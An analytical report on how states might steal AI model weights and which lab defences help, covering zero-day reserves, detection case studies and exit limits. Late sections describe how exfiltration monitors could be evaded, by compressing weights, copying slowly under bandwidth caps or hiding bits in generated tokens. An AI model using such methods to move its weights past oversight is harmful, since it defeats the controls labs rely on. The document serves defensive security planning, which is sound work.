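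Exploits for the hardest targets cost much more than they used to. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited reports of more than $100,000 for the most valuable exploits. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits in 2024, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. These prices are for a complete, reliable exploit sold exclusively to one buyer, so a single flaw is worth much less. People in the industry said prices had risen because better product security made exploits harder and slower to build.

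This is an example of cost imposition, which means making an attacker spend more for the same result, whether or not the defence stops the attack. How much the extra expense matters to a state depends on the operation. A $6 million iPhone exploit would take more than half the $10 million budget of RAND's standard state operation, but only a small share of a top-priority operation's budget. Higher prices can therefore put some targets out of reach of a state's standard operations without protecting the target it wants most.

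Hardening can also work by using up a state's stock of exploits. Suppose a state has ten zero-days that work against hardened labs, and loses each one when it uses it. As long as the labs leave open paths that don't require a zero-day, the state can steal from all of them repeatedly and still have ten. After the labs close those paths, ten thefts exhaust the stock unless the state restocks. The state may still get the weights it wants most, but it has to choose which weights to steal and how many zero-days to keep for targets other than labs. Much of the benefit goes to those other targets, and the lab that paid for the hardening may still lose its weights.

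### What states spent in 2025

Some states spend several zero-days a year. In Google's annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They attribute at least ten to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as the year before. All 90 now have patches, so the attackers can no longer use them against anyone who installs updates.

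The Chinese groups also seem to share exploits with one another and use them widely. A state probably wouldn't allow this if it were saving the exploits for one important target. Either it had many more, or it expected these to stop working soon anyway. But like other incident records, the count can't include zero-days that a state is still saving.

Hardening has had some effect on which products attackers target. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that browser makers' efforts are working. They add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Almost half of the zero-days were in business software and equipment, including routers and security devices at the edge of company networks, where monitoring tools usually don't run. A lab with a well-protected browser on every laptop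 may still have such a device on its network.

Several attacks on phones chained three or more flaws together, because newer protections had made a single flaw insufficient. Such a chain is more fragile than one flaw. If three flaws each have an independent 0.87 chance of surviving the year, the chance that all three survive is 0.66. A state with spare flaws for each link can repair the chain, but it needs a larger stock to keep one capability working.

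### What AI bug-finding does to reserves

All the lifetimes above date from before AI systems could search large programs for flaws. Pesoli and colleagues bring together the results that Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code over two weeks. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were real vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these serious.

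In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in Firefox. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that counted just over 400 serious flaws in Firefox in the three years from 2009 to 2012. The newer figure includes minor flaws, but the pace has clearly increased.

Some of these 423 flaws were probably in a state's reserve, but how many is unknown. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, specialists working for governments and brokers have searched the same old programs for more than two decades, so they may already know of flaws that are new to the public. The effect on *P* depends on how many flaws remain. If Firefox had 1,000 exploitable flaws, fixing 400 at random would destroy 40 per cent of the reserves that depended on one of them. If it had 20,000, fixing 400 would destroy 2 per cent. Ablon and Bogart couldn't tell from their own data whether rediscovery was rare because flaws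 were plentiful or because they were very hard to find.

AI may also increase rediscovery by making different groups search in similar ways. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers seldom found the same flaws partly because they searched differently. If both now run similar AI models on the same code, they should find more of the same flaws, and a state's new discoveries won't last as long as its old ones.

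### The limit set by patching

Finding a flaw doesn't reduce a state's reserve until the maker has fixed it and the lab has installed the fix. Before the maker can fix it, someone has to check the report. The Firefox campaign produced five reports for each real vulnerability. If each report takes between half an hour and two hours to check, as Pesoli and colleagues assume for illustration, the campaign's 112 reports needed 56 to 224 hours of expert time.

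Mozilla can afford this, and it already had a system for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers who do the same work in the evenings, and AI gives them more reports to handle but no more time. A lab may use hundreds of components from such projects. Pesoli and colleagues say the bottleneck is shifting from finding flaws to checking and fixing them.

Suppose AI tools find half of a program's flaws in a year, but the maker releases, and the lab installs, fixes for only two in five of them within that year. Then the chance that a reserve survives falls by 20 per cent instead of 50. The unfixed flaws also become more dangerous if reports of them leak, and a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Of the 884 flaws that the firm VulnCheck first saw attackers use in 2025, attackers were already using 29 per cent by the day they entered the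 public catalogue. For most of the rest, a lab that patched quickly had a chance to do so before attacks began.

### The same tools restock attackers

A state can run an AI model on the same code and keep what it finds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview campaign against one operating system produced several dozen findings from a thousand runs, for under $20,000 in total. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that each finding cost at most about $400 to $800. A state that can replace a zero-day this cheaply gives up less when it uses one.

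Finding a flaw is still far from having a working exploit to hold in reserve. In another of Anthropic's experiments, several hundred attempts at writing exploits cost about $4,000 and produced two that worked, but only in a test version of Firefox with some of its protections removed. Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect cheap candidate flaws to coexist with expensive, reliable exploit chains. They base this on results up to May 2026 and warn that capabilities and prices are changing quickly.

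States may also have material that other researchers lack. In a 2025 campaign that Charrier and colleagues attribute to Chinese spies, the intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. Having the code makes it much easier to search for flaws, with or without AI. The makers also have the code, along with test systems and the authority to release a fix, so they have the advantage if they look first. But a state could find the flaws before makers of network equipment that seldom examine their old code.

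Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up both sides in 2026. Story and den Besten are more worried in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (September 2026). They write that attackers have so far saved zero-days for valuable targets because supply was limited, and that faster discovery could expose more organisations. Their paper is about one-way network devices and doesn't measure this effect. A rise in Google's next count wouldn't settle the question either, since it could mean that states have restocked or are hurrying to use their zero-days before someone patches them.

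For premise 3, though, both effects of AI bug-finding make states readier to spend zero-days, because a reserve is less worth saving if it expires sooner or is easier to replace. A state may still lack a zero-day that works against a particular lab when it wants the weights, but that uncertainty concerns premise 2.

### Agents, cover identities and close-access teams

Axelrod and Iliev count insiders among the capabilities their model covers, and compare the timing problem to that of a double agent, who may be worth saving for an important deception but could be discovered first. A zero-day in common software works against many targets, but an agent inside a lab works only against that lab, so a state that uses the agent mainly gives up access to the lab's future models.

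This can be a strong reason to wait. Suppose an agent can copy the weights only once, so *S* = 0. With *w* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.8, waiting a year is worth 0.72 times the value of next year's model. The state should wait if it expects that model to be worth at least 39 per cent more than the present one. When models improve quickly, it could wait for several generations. Waiting is riskier if the lab regularly reviews who can reach the weights, because the agent may lose access. The state could then decide to steal a less valuable model sooner.

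How much else the state loses depends on who the agent is. If the police arrest an employee whom the state has threatened or bribed, it may lose little besides the access. A trained officer with a false work history could take years to replace. No broker sells such officers, so no market price limits the loss the way it does for an exploit.

A cover identity is closer to a zero-day, because an intelligence service can use it against several organisations until someone connects it with spying. But exposing one identity may expose others, since investigators can look for any that share its details, such as an invented former employer.

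A state probably risks the most in a single failure when it sends a close-access team. It may lose the officers, their equipment and their identities together, and end up in a public dispute with the country where they were working. Axelrod and Iliev would subtract such political harm from the gain, and for these operations the harm can easily exceed the value of the lost capability. A state might therefore use a zero-day against a lab with little hesitation and still refuse to send a team.

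### When the prize is large enough

Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that a valuable enough target will exceed any threshold a state sets for using its reserve. They are right in the timing model. A state gains nothing by waiting when the stakes are already as high as they can be, because no better opportunity can come later. If stealing a particular lab's weights is the best use the state will ever have for its reserve, it should use the reserve.

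But in the model, the state always gets the prize when it uses the capability. If the attack may fail, the relevant stakes are the value of the weights multiplied by the chance of success. The threshold in the first example was 2.33. If the weights are worth 6, the stakes reach that threshold only if the attack has at least a 39 per cent chance of success. If the weights are worth 100, far more than anything else the state could use the capability for, a 2.3 per cent chance is enough.

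The objection therefore holds for a model that is worth many times more to the state than the reserve's other uses, provided the state doesn't expect a better model soon or fear the political consequences of exposure. It also nearly holds for a state with so many zero-days that losing one hardly matters. It is much weaker for a model only slightly better than what the state can download for free. Between these cases, much depends on whether the reserve gets the state to the weights or only into the network. If a zero-day gets the state into the network nine times out of ten but limits on outgoing data stop nine thefts in ten, the overall chance of stealing the weights is 9 per cent, and weights worth 6 no longer justify using the zero-day.

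## Whether escalation is easier to detect, and what detection gains

A state that escalates may still fail because somebody notices the operation in time. The fourth premise of the escalation argument leaves little room for this, since it holds that the more demanding attack path succeeds about as often as the less demanding one did. People who doubt the premise usually reply that a more demanding path takes more steps, and each step gives the defender another chance to notice.

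### The arithmetic of staying hidden

Suppose an operation takes *n* steps and the defender notices each one with probability *d*, independently of the others. Then

chance of staying hidden = (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If *d* is 10 per cent, a three-step operation stays hidden 73 per cent of the time and an eight-step one 43 per cent. A lab that closes a three-step path and leaves the state with an eight-step one therefore lowers the state's chance of success by 30 percentage points, provided the lab can stop every operation it detects.

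The state can cancel this gain by being quieter. If each of eight steps has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, the state stays hidden 72 per cent of the time, about as often as before. This is a realistic worry, since a capability is expensive partly because few defenders know what to look for.

Hardening can also push an attacker towards a path with fewer visible steps. An employee who already has access to the weights doesn't need to break into anything. If the lab could notice only the recruitment and the copying, and had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each, the theft would stay hidden 90 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the path the lab closed. The lab may still be better off, because the state first has to find a willing employee. If the chance of finding one is 40 per cent, the state's overall chance of stealing the weights undetected is 36 per cent.

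Hardening makes detection harder in this way only if the attacker chose the first path because it was cheap. A state that cared mainly about secrecy would have started with the employee.

### Why the steps are not independent

Whatever hides one step of an operation often hides the next. A lab that doesn't monitor its network equipment will miss every step an intruder takes there.

Suppose half of all labs notice nothing and the other half notice each step 20 per cent of the time. The average chance of noticing a step is still 10 per cent, and three steps stay hidden 76 per cent of the time, close to the original figure. But eight steps now stay hidden 58 per cent of the time instead of 43. More steps cannot bring the figure below 50 per cent, because half the labs never notice any.

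The attacker's skill has a similar effect, since long and difficult operations tend to come from the services that are best at hiding. Dependence can also help the defender, because one odd event may lead an investigator to the intruder's other actions, as happened at the security firm FireEye in 2020.

### The team beside the chemical weapons watchdog

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, is the best-documented example of a service that turns to close access when remote hacking fails. In 2018 an American grand jury charged seven of its officers with hacking sports bodies, a nuclear company and other organisations. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania), officers travelled to a target when remote hacking had produced no passwords, or only passwords for accounts with too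 little access. They broke into Wi-Fi networks at offices and hotels, then handed the access to colleagues in Russia. Russia denied these accusations.

The dates only partly fit this order, because the GRU seems to have started preparing for close access before it knew whether phishing would work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes the trips to Rio de Janeiro as a likely result of failed or insufficient remote hacking. But one officer was already in Rio from 10 to 19 July 2016, and the earliest dated remote activity against the World Anti-Doping Agency in the indictment is a scan of its network on 18 July. In early August, the officers sent phishing emails to the agency and obtained several employees' passwords. Later that month, a team in Rio captured the login of an Olympic anti-doping official, which gave access to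 some of the agency's medical records.

Close access also succeeded only partly. The official's login did not open the wider database. The hackers got into the mailbox of an American anti-doping official who was in Rio, but when they tried the same credentials on 33 of that agency's other systems, every attempt failed. Limiting what each account could reach, a fairly basic measure, therefore reduced what the GRU gained from sending people across the world.

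In April 2018, four officers flew to The Hague to attack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. They parked a hired car beside its headquarters, with an antenna in the boot pointing at the building. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* describes how military intelligence stopped them. The intelligence service noticed the men on 11 April, the day after they landed, while routinely tracking foreign states' activities. It worked out what they were preparing and against whom, partly with information from a partner service. It intervened on the afternoon of 13 April, when the equipment was already running, and expelled all four from the country.

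The Russian attempt to hack the OPCW was detected before it caused any loss. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the OPCW's security had held, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018).

The operation had many visible steps that a remote attack lacks. An embassy employee met the men at the airport. They travelled on diplomatic passports, two of which had numbers that differed by a single digit. They stayed in hotels next to the target and photographed it, and one of them still had the receipt for a taxi from the street behind the GRU's barracks. These steps support the view that escalation is easier to detect, but it was a national intelligence service that saw them, and the OPCW itself probably could not have. A lab in the same position would depend on its host country to watch the right people.

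It is unclear whether hardening had forced the GRU to come in person, because neither the indictment nor the Dutch account describes a failed remote attack on the OPCW. If there was such an attack, basic security contributed to the capture; otherwise it played no known part.

The GRU soon returned to a cheap method. *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) describes British accusations that its officers posed as Swiss authorities in phishing emails to OPCW officials in May 2018. By 2022, the same unit could also do without the hired car, and it reached a Washington organisation's Wi-Fi through hacked computers next door.

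### A second phone at FireEye

In 2020 hackers tampered with updates for Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, and used them to break into customers' systems. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye was one of the victims. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021), its chief executive's testimony to Congress, describes how the firm found out.

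In late November, an alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for a FireEye employee's account. Employees do this whenever they buy a new phone, and Mandia called it a "severity-zero alert" in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. FireEye asked the employee anyway, and he had not registered the phone.

FireEye detected the intruders only after they had reached the tools it uses to test its customers' defences. It could still limit the damage, so it published more than 500 countermeasures against those tools. Three months later, Mandia had seen no sign that anyone had used the tools.

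Basic hardening helped expose the intruders at FireEye, but it had also let them in. Logging in required a code as well as a password, so the intruders had to add a new phone, which gave them away. A company that relied on passwords alone would have had no new phone to notice. But the intruders had got in through hostile code inside a genuine software update, and installing updates is also a basic security measure.

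FireEye then had to find out how the attackers had entered. It put more than 100 employees on the investigation and exhausted almost every other lead before it took the Orion software apart and found the implant. It told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the implant the next day.

Other organisations had noticed something months earlier. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* cites a Wired report that the US Department of Justice saw unusual traffic from a server running Orion in late May but did not realise what it had found. The security firm Volexity suspected the Orion server at a think tank, but says in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020) that it never fully understood the breach and so could not report it to SolarWinds. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, found odd activity on its own Orion server in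 September, according to a Wired passage that ReversingLabs quotes. In the formula, all three would count as successful detections, but the campaign continued until December.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which the company uses to certify that someone has logged in. A flaw in Microsoft's checks made the key work for business accounts too, so the hackers could open almost any mailbox in its Exchange Online service without a password. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts.

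A forged login lets intruders skip the step at which most organisations look for them. The State Department detected the hackers at a later step, reading the mail, which they had to do however they got in. The department had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes, and in mid-June it produced several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft. CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, later re-enacted the theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving the records that triggered the alerts.

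The hackers had downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails before anyone detected them. The Commerce Department had not bought the premium licence that included the relevant log, and it learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first entered.

A lapse in basic maintenance made the key useful. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, stopped replacing them after an outage that year, and had no alert for old ones. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and judged the intrusion preventable. The hackers' key looked like an extraordinary reserve, but it would have been worthless by 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule.

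When Microsoft revoked the key, the hackers almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. As at the OPCW, attackers who had lost a difficult path tried a simple one next. A lab that had neglected its basic defences because it assumed its attackers no longer used such methods would have been an easy target at that point.

The number of victims probably made both the SolarWinds campaign and the Microsoft key theft easier to discover. If each of the 22 organisations affected by the key theft had only a 5 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice was 68 per cent. A state that used such a key against a single lab would face only a 5 per cent chance of being noticed. SolarWinds exposed thousands of organisations, and it took one unusually capable victim to explain what several others had only partly seen. If a state attacks only one lab, that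 lab can't rely on anyone else to raise the alarm.

### Intruders who stayed for a year

Some expensive operations stay hidden for more than a year. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google (2025) describe a campaign against American law firms, technology companies and other businesses in which the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. The Google team attributes the campaign to groups with suspected links to China. To keep their access, the intruders installed a program called BRICKSTORM on network appliances, which monitoring tools usually don't cover and security teams often leave out of their inventories.

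These intruders moved between machines, collected passwords, read the mail of developers and administrators, and downloaded source code. If each of these steps had carried an independent chance of detection, the intruders should have been caught and removed within weeks. But most of what they did left little or no trace in the records that defenders check. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a new copy of their malware that would lie dormant for months, so they were evidently watching the investigation.

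Defenders may also learn little when they do find such an intruder. On average, the intruders stayed longer than many victims kept their logs, so Yoder and colleagues often couldn't tell how they had entered. In at least one case, they used a zero-day. Where the entry method is unknown, they may also have used a zero-day, which would have remained secret even though the victim eventually discovered the operation.

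Figures for all kinds of attack combined look much better for defenders. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers the firm's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery, up from 11 the year before. But in 14 per cent of cases the attackers themselves told the victim, as criminals do to collect a ransom. Mandiant links the rise in long stays to espionage and to North Korean IT workers. Endigest, a service that summarises technical articles automatically, gives a figure of 122 days for those two groups. The North Koreans take remote jobs under false names, so their long stays are consistent with the idea that insiders need to take few visible steps.

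These figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found. Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The record also omits defenders' unpublicised successes, such as when a service quietly sends a team home. When the Dutch defence minister publicised the operation in The Hague, she added, "We do not normally do this." The missing cases therefore include the best-hidden thefts and some of the best defence, and outsiders can't tell which are more common.

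### How a used reserve becomes a useless one

A state that uses a reserve does not necessarily lose it. It loses the reserve only if defenders detect the operation, identify the capability the state used, and neutralise it, so that it no longer works against well-maintained systems. Suppose defenders detect half of all uses, identify the capability in half of those cases, and neutralise it in 80 per cent of those. The state then loses its reserve in only one use in five.

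An incident in Lausanne shows the gap between the stages. In September 2016, according to the indictment, a GRU team used a hotel's Wi-Fi to break into a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop. The next day the official noticed that the "sent" folder contained a message he or she had not written, with a garbled signature. The hackers still moved on to the network of the official's organisation in Canada and stayed there for almost five weeks, until the organisation took the network offline.

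Operation Triangulation went through all the stages. In June 2023 Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported that someone had been infecting its employees' iPhones through invisible messages that worked without being opened. The attackers combined four zero-days, and the oldest traces dated from 2019. Kaspersky had noticed odd traffic while monitoring its office Wi-Fi, then spent months reconstructing the attack. Apple patched the flaws for all iPhone users. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible.

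The table compares timing in four cases. The SolarWinds start date comes from Wired's statement, in Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed*, that the hackers had been inside various networks for four to nine months before the exposure.

| Operation | In use from | First noticed | Understood | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in The Hague | 13 April 2018 | 11 April 2018 | By 12 April | 13 April, for this team only |
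| SolarWinds updates | About March 2020 | Late May 2020 | December 2020 | December 2020, except where intruders were already inside |
| Microsoft signing key | May 2023 | Mid-June 2023 | Late June 2023, except how the hackers got the key | Late June 2023 |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 or earlier | First half of 2023 | During 2023 | By July 2023 |

Except in The Hague, where the defenders were ahead, attackers used every capability for at least a month before anyone else understood it. The exceptions in the table also matter. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy activated a "kill switch" that stopped the SolarWinds implant from operating, but it did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained its key, including an insider and a quantum computer, but still didn't know the answer when the Cyber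 Safety Review Board reported in March 2024. It had neutralised the key, but possibly not the method used to obtain it.

### Why late detection does not bring back the weights

Spies who read a ministry's mail learn something new every day, so the ministry gains from stopping them even if it does so late. Suppose the hackers with Microsoft's key could have read a State Department mailbox for a year, but lost access after six weeks. If the mail was equally valuable throughout the year, the department protected 88 per cent of its value.

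Weights are different because the thief needs only one complete copy. At 100 megabits per second, copying five terabytes takes a little over four and a half days. A lab that notices on the third day can cut the connection and leave the thief with only part of the model, which is probably of little use. If the lab notices on the sixth day, the thief already has the whole model, and the lab can't undo that by changing anything on its own network.

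The lengths of stay in the public figures show how demanding this deadline is. If discovery is equally likely on every day, they imply the following chances that an intruder remains unnoticed:

| Stay before discovery | For 5 days | For 30 days | For 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases in 2025) | 78% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 122 days (taken as an average, espionage and North Korean IT workers) | 96% | 78% | 23% |
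| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 99% | 93% | 63% |

A typical victim of the BRICKSTORM intruders would have had about a 1 per cent chance of catching them during five days of copying. If the whole operation, from entry to the end of copying, took half a year, the chance would rise to 37 per cent. Detection therefore protects weights mainly when the attacker needs a long time to reach and copy them. Adding steps to an attack helps if they take time, and slowing the copying helps whichever path the attacker took.

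A lab ought to be better at detecting intruders than these victims were, because it can watch access to a few valuable files more closely than a law firm can watch all its mail. The State Department's success supports this, since its rule monitored access to what the hackers wanted instead of how they got in. But no public data show how quickly any lab would notice someone copying its weights.

Late detection still has some value to a lab. As in ordinary espionage, an intruder who has copied one model may be waiting for the next. A BRICKSTORM-length stay could cover several generations of models, and removing the intruder halfway would protect the later ones. A lab that knows its weights were stolen can also warn its government, which can then prepare for what the thief might do with them.

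### Who gains when a reserve comes to light

Most of the benefit of exposing a reserve goes to people other than the victim who exposed it. Apple's patches came too late to recover what the attackers had taken from Kaspersky's phones, but they protected other iPhone owners. FireEye's discovery allowed other SolarWinds customers, including at least nine US federal agencies, to look for intruders they had not known about. The State Department's alert led Microsoft to 21 more hacked organisations. It also helped customers the hackers had never attacked, because Microsoft began to offer free access to the log that had revealed the intrusion. Microsoft had charged extra for that log until lawmakers criticised it, according to CIO Dive.

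Exposure can also help a later victim. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of the same hackers' infrastructure forced them to use a less sophisticated network in 2023, which was easier to identify once the investigation began.

Suppose a state uses a zero-day to steal a model, which costs the lab $100 million. A month later, the lab finds the zero-day and the vendor patches it, which spares other organisations $150 million of damage. The total damage is $100 million, instead of the $250 million it would have been if the zero-day had gone undetected. The lab loses $100 million either way, and its only private gain is that the same zero-day can't be used to steal its next model.

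Whether the public ends up better off depends on the stolen model. If the model is only slightly better than what anyone can download, the public loses little from the theft and may gain more from the patches. If a thief could use it to cause serious harm, the people who benefit from safer phones and mail servers are also exposed to that harm, and the patches do nothing to reduce it. In that case, forcing a state to reveal its reserve does little to make up for losing the weights, although it may have greatly helped a foreign ministry that used the same software.

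## What follows for spending on AI lab security

Most of a lab's security measures block a particular way in. A few protect the weights however the attacker gets in, so a lab can buy them without knowing whether a state has a better path in reserve. The lab has to decide how to divide its money between the two kinds, and how early to start on buildings and hardware that take years to complete.

### Closing one path and binding every path

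Phishing-resistant login keys, prompt updates and supplier checks each close a particular path. An exit limit, which restricts what data can leave a system, constrains a thief who used a stolen password as much as one who used a zero-day. Letting fewer people and machines reach the weights and monitoring the weights for unusual copying are nearly as general.

In the earlier example, a criminal, a contractor and a state each chose among five paths. Suppose an exit limit cuts every path's chance of success to a fifth of what it was. The table shows each attacker's chance of getting the weights on the path it would then choose.

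| The lab's measures | Criminal | Contractor | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Credentials path closed | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Credentials and supplier paths closed | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Exit limit only | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Exit limit, credentials path closed | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Exit limit, credentials and supplier paths closed | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The state attacks in every row. The exit limit doesn't change the state's decision, but it lowers *s*, the chance that an attacker who carries on succeeds. Sceptics of hardening can accept this result, because the example assumes that the state has a working path the lab hasn't closed.

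With an exit limit alone, even the criminal keeps trying, because stolen credentials are so cheap that a 10 per cent chance of success is still worth taking. Once the lab has also closed the credentials and supplier paths, the criminal and the contractor stop. The limit then adds no protection against them, but it cuts the state's chance of success by 40 percentage points. It also discourages less determined states. The zero-day held in reserve costs $8 million and now works one time in ten, so it is worth using only if the weights are worth more than $80 million to the attacker, compared with $16 million without the limit.

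A state that makes five independent attempts, one on each path, would succeed at least once 38 per cent of the time with the limit in place, compared with 95.5 per cent without it. But attempts to beat the same limit are unlikely to be independent. If there is a one-in-five chance that the limit has a flaw the state can exploit, and the limit otherwise stops every attempt, the state's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts falls to 19 per cent.

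Restricting access works similarly. If 500 employees can copy the weights and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of helping a thief, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 39 per cent. With ten such employees, it is 1 per cent. A state would concentrate on those ten. If its extra attention made each of them ten times as likely to give in, the chance would rise to nearly 10 per cent, still only about a quarter of the original 39 per cent.

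Monitoring near the weights also works whichever path an attacker takes. The US State Department similarly caught intruders by monitoring its mailboxes rather than its logins. Monitoring helps only if the lab can react before the attacker finishes copying the weights, and a limit on outbound data gives it more time.

### How an exit limit buys time

The time a thief needs to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. The table applies this to a five-terabyte model and shows the thief's chance of staying hidden while copying, if defenders take 393 days on average to notice an intruder, as they did in the BRICKSTORM campaign.

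| Outbound limit | Whole file | Stays hidden | File shrunk to a fifth | Stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 4.6 days | 99% | 0.9 days | over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 46 days | 89% | 9 days | 98% |
| 1 megabit per second | 463 days | 31% | 93 days | 79% |

Defenders who respond slowly gain little from an upload limit unless it is very tight, and a thief who can compress the weights recovers much of the time the limit adds. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this compression and still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. A lab should therefore set its limit for the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, rather than for the file it stores.

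The limit also has to hold when an attacker controls the lab's computers. A firewall is software, so an intruder may be able to change its rules. Story and den Besten explain that a one-way network device, or data diode, is different because its hardware can physically send data in only one direction. If a system can only receive data, its secrets stay inside even after an attacker takes it over. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built one from parts that cost about $70. They found it harder to make the software reliable, because the receiving computer can't request lost data again.

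A lab could use a diode to bring training data in, but it can't put one around a model that has to answer questions, because the answers must get out. That model needs an outbound link, and how narrow the link can be depends on how much text the model is supposed to produce. At four bytes per token, one megabit per second allows about 2.7 billion tokens a day, which may be enough for a research group. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out four terabytes of text daily. A thief who could disguise weights as answers might get the whole model out of such a service in little more than a day.

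For busy services, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) develops a system that checks whether outgoing text is what the model would have produced. The paper recommends combining this check with exit limits, which it says Anthropic already uses, and with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that the lab can run after every answer while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught every simulated thief who didn't know the random numbers behind the model's choice of words. Some who did know them escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token and a trillion tokens a day, stealing five terabytes would take more than three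 and a half years. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few long answers. Output checking can therefore slow the theft of weights considerably, but it offers little protection for small secrets.

### Ways around the limit

By copying the weights slowly, a thief can stay below any limit on outgoing data short of a full block. This matters little if open models will have caught up by the time the copying ends. Otherwise, the lab needs to set a tighter limit or change where and how it stores the weights before the copying is complete.

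A thief could bypass the network by carrying the data out, since five terabytes fit on a portable drive. Guards, searches and a rule that nobody works alone near the machines make this harder. Encryption that only the lab's own chips can undo would make a stolen drive useless unless the thief also got the key.

An exit limit on one data centre also doesn't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A lab may have the same weights at a cloud provider, on a research cluster and in a backup, and a state will look for the copy with the loosest limit on outgoing data. An exit limit therefore constrains every path only after the lab has found all its copies and deleted those it doesn't need.

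Finally, a thief can steal training methods instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against training methods, 38 from RAND's earlier list for weights and six new. Bandwidth limits can't stop an employee from describing a method to someone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power for the same result. A state short of chips might well prefer the methods to one finished model.

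### The draft standard for the highest level

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed public plan for securing every attack path. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from leading labs. The group hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a lab will be able to put security against the most capable states in place within six months of deciding to. That is realistic only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already there, so the first version concentrates on requirements that take years to meet.

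The design has an outer network with no connection to the internet. Inside it are "weight enclaves", small isolated zones for the machines that need the weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the outgoing data rate, which is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. Only tested and signed code runs inside, so researchers can't experiment there interactively. Each enclave stays within one facility. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

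The task force assumes that the model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. It suggests keeping the output small by, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave. The design is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own research and whose best model would be more valuable used inside the company than offered to the public. It suits such a lab much better than one that sells the same model to millions of people.

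The chips should decrypt the weights only internally, so that a hacked host computer can't read them. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of their protection, and commercial chip makers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. The staff requirements include five levels of vetting. Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and always at least two at a time. These areas have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them.

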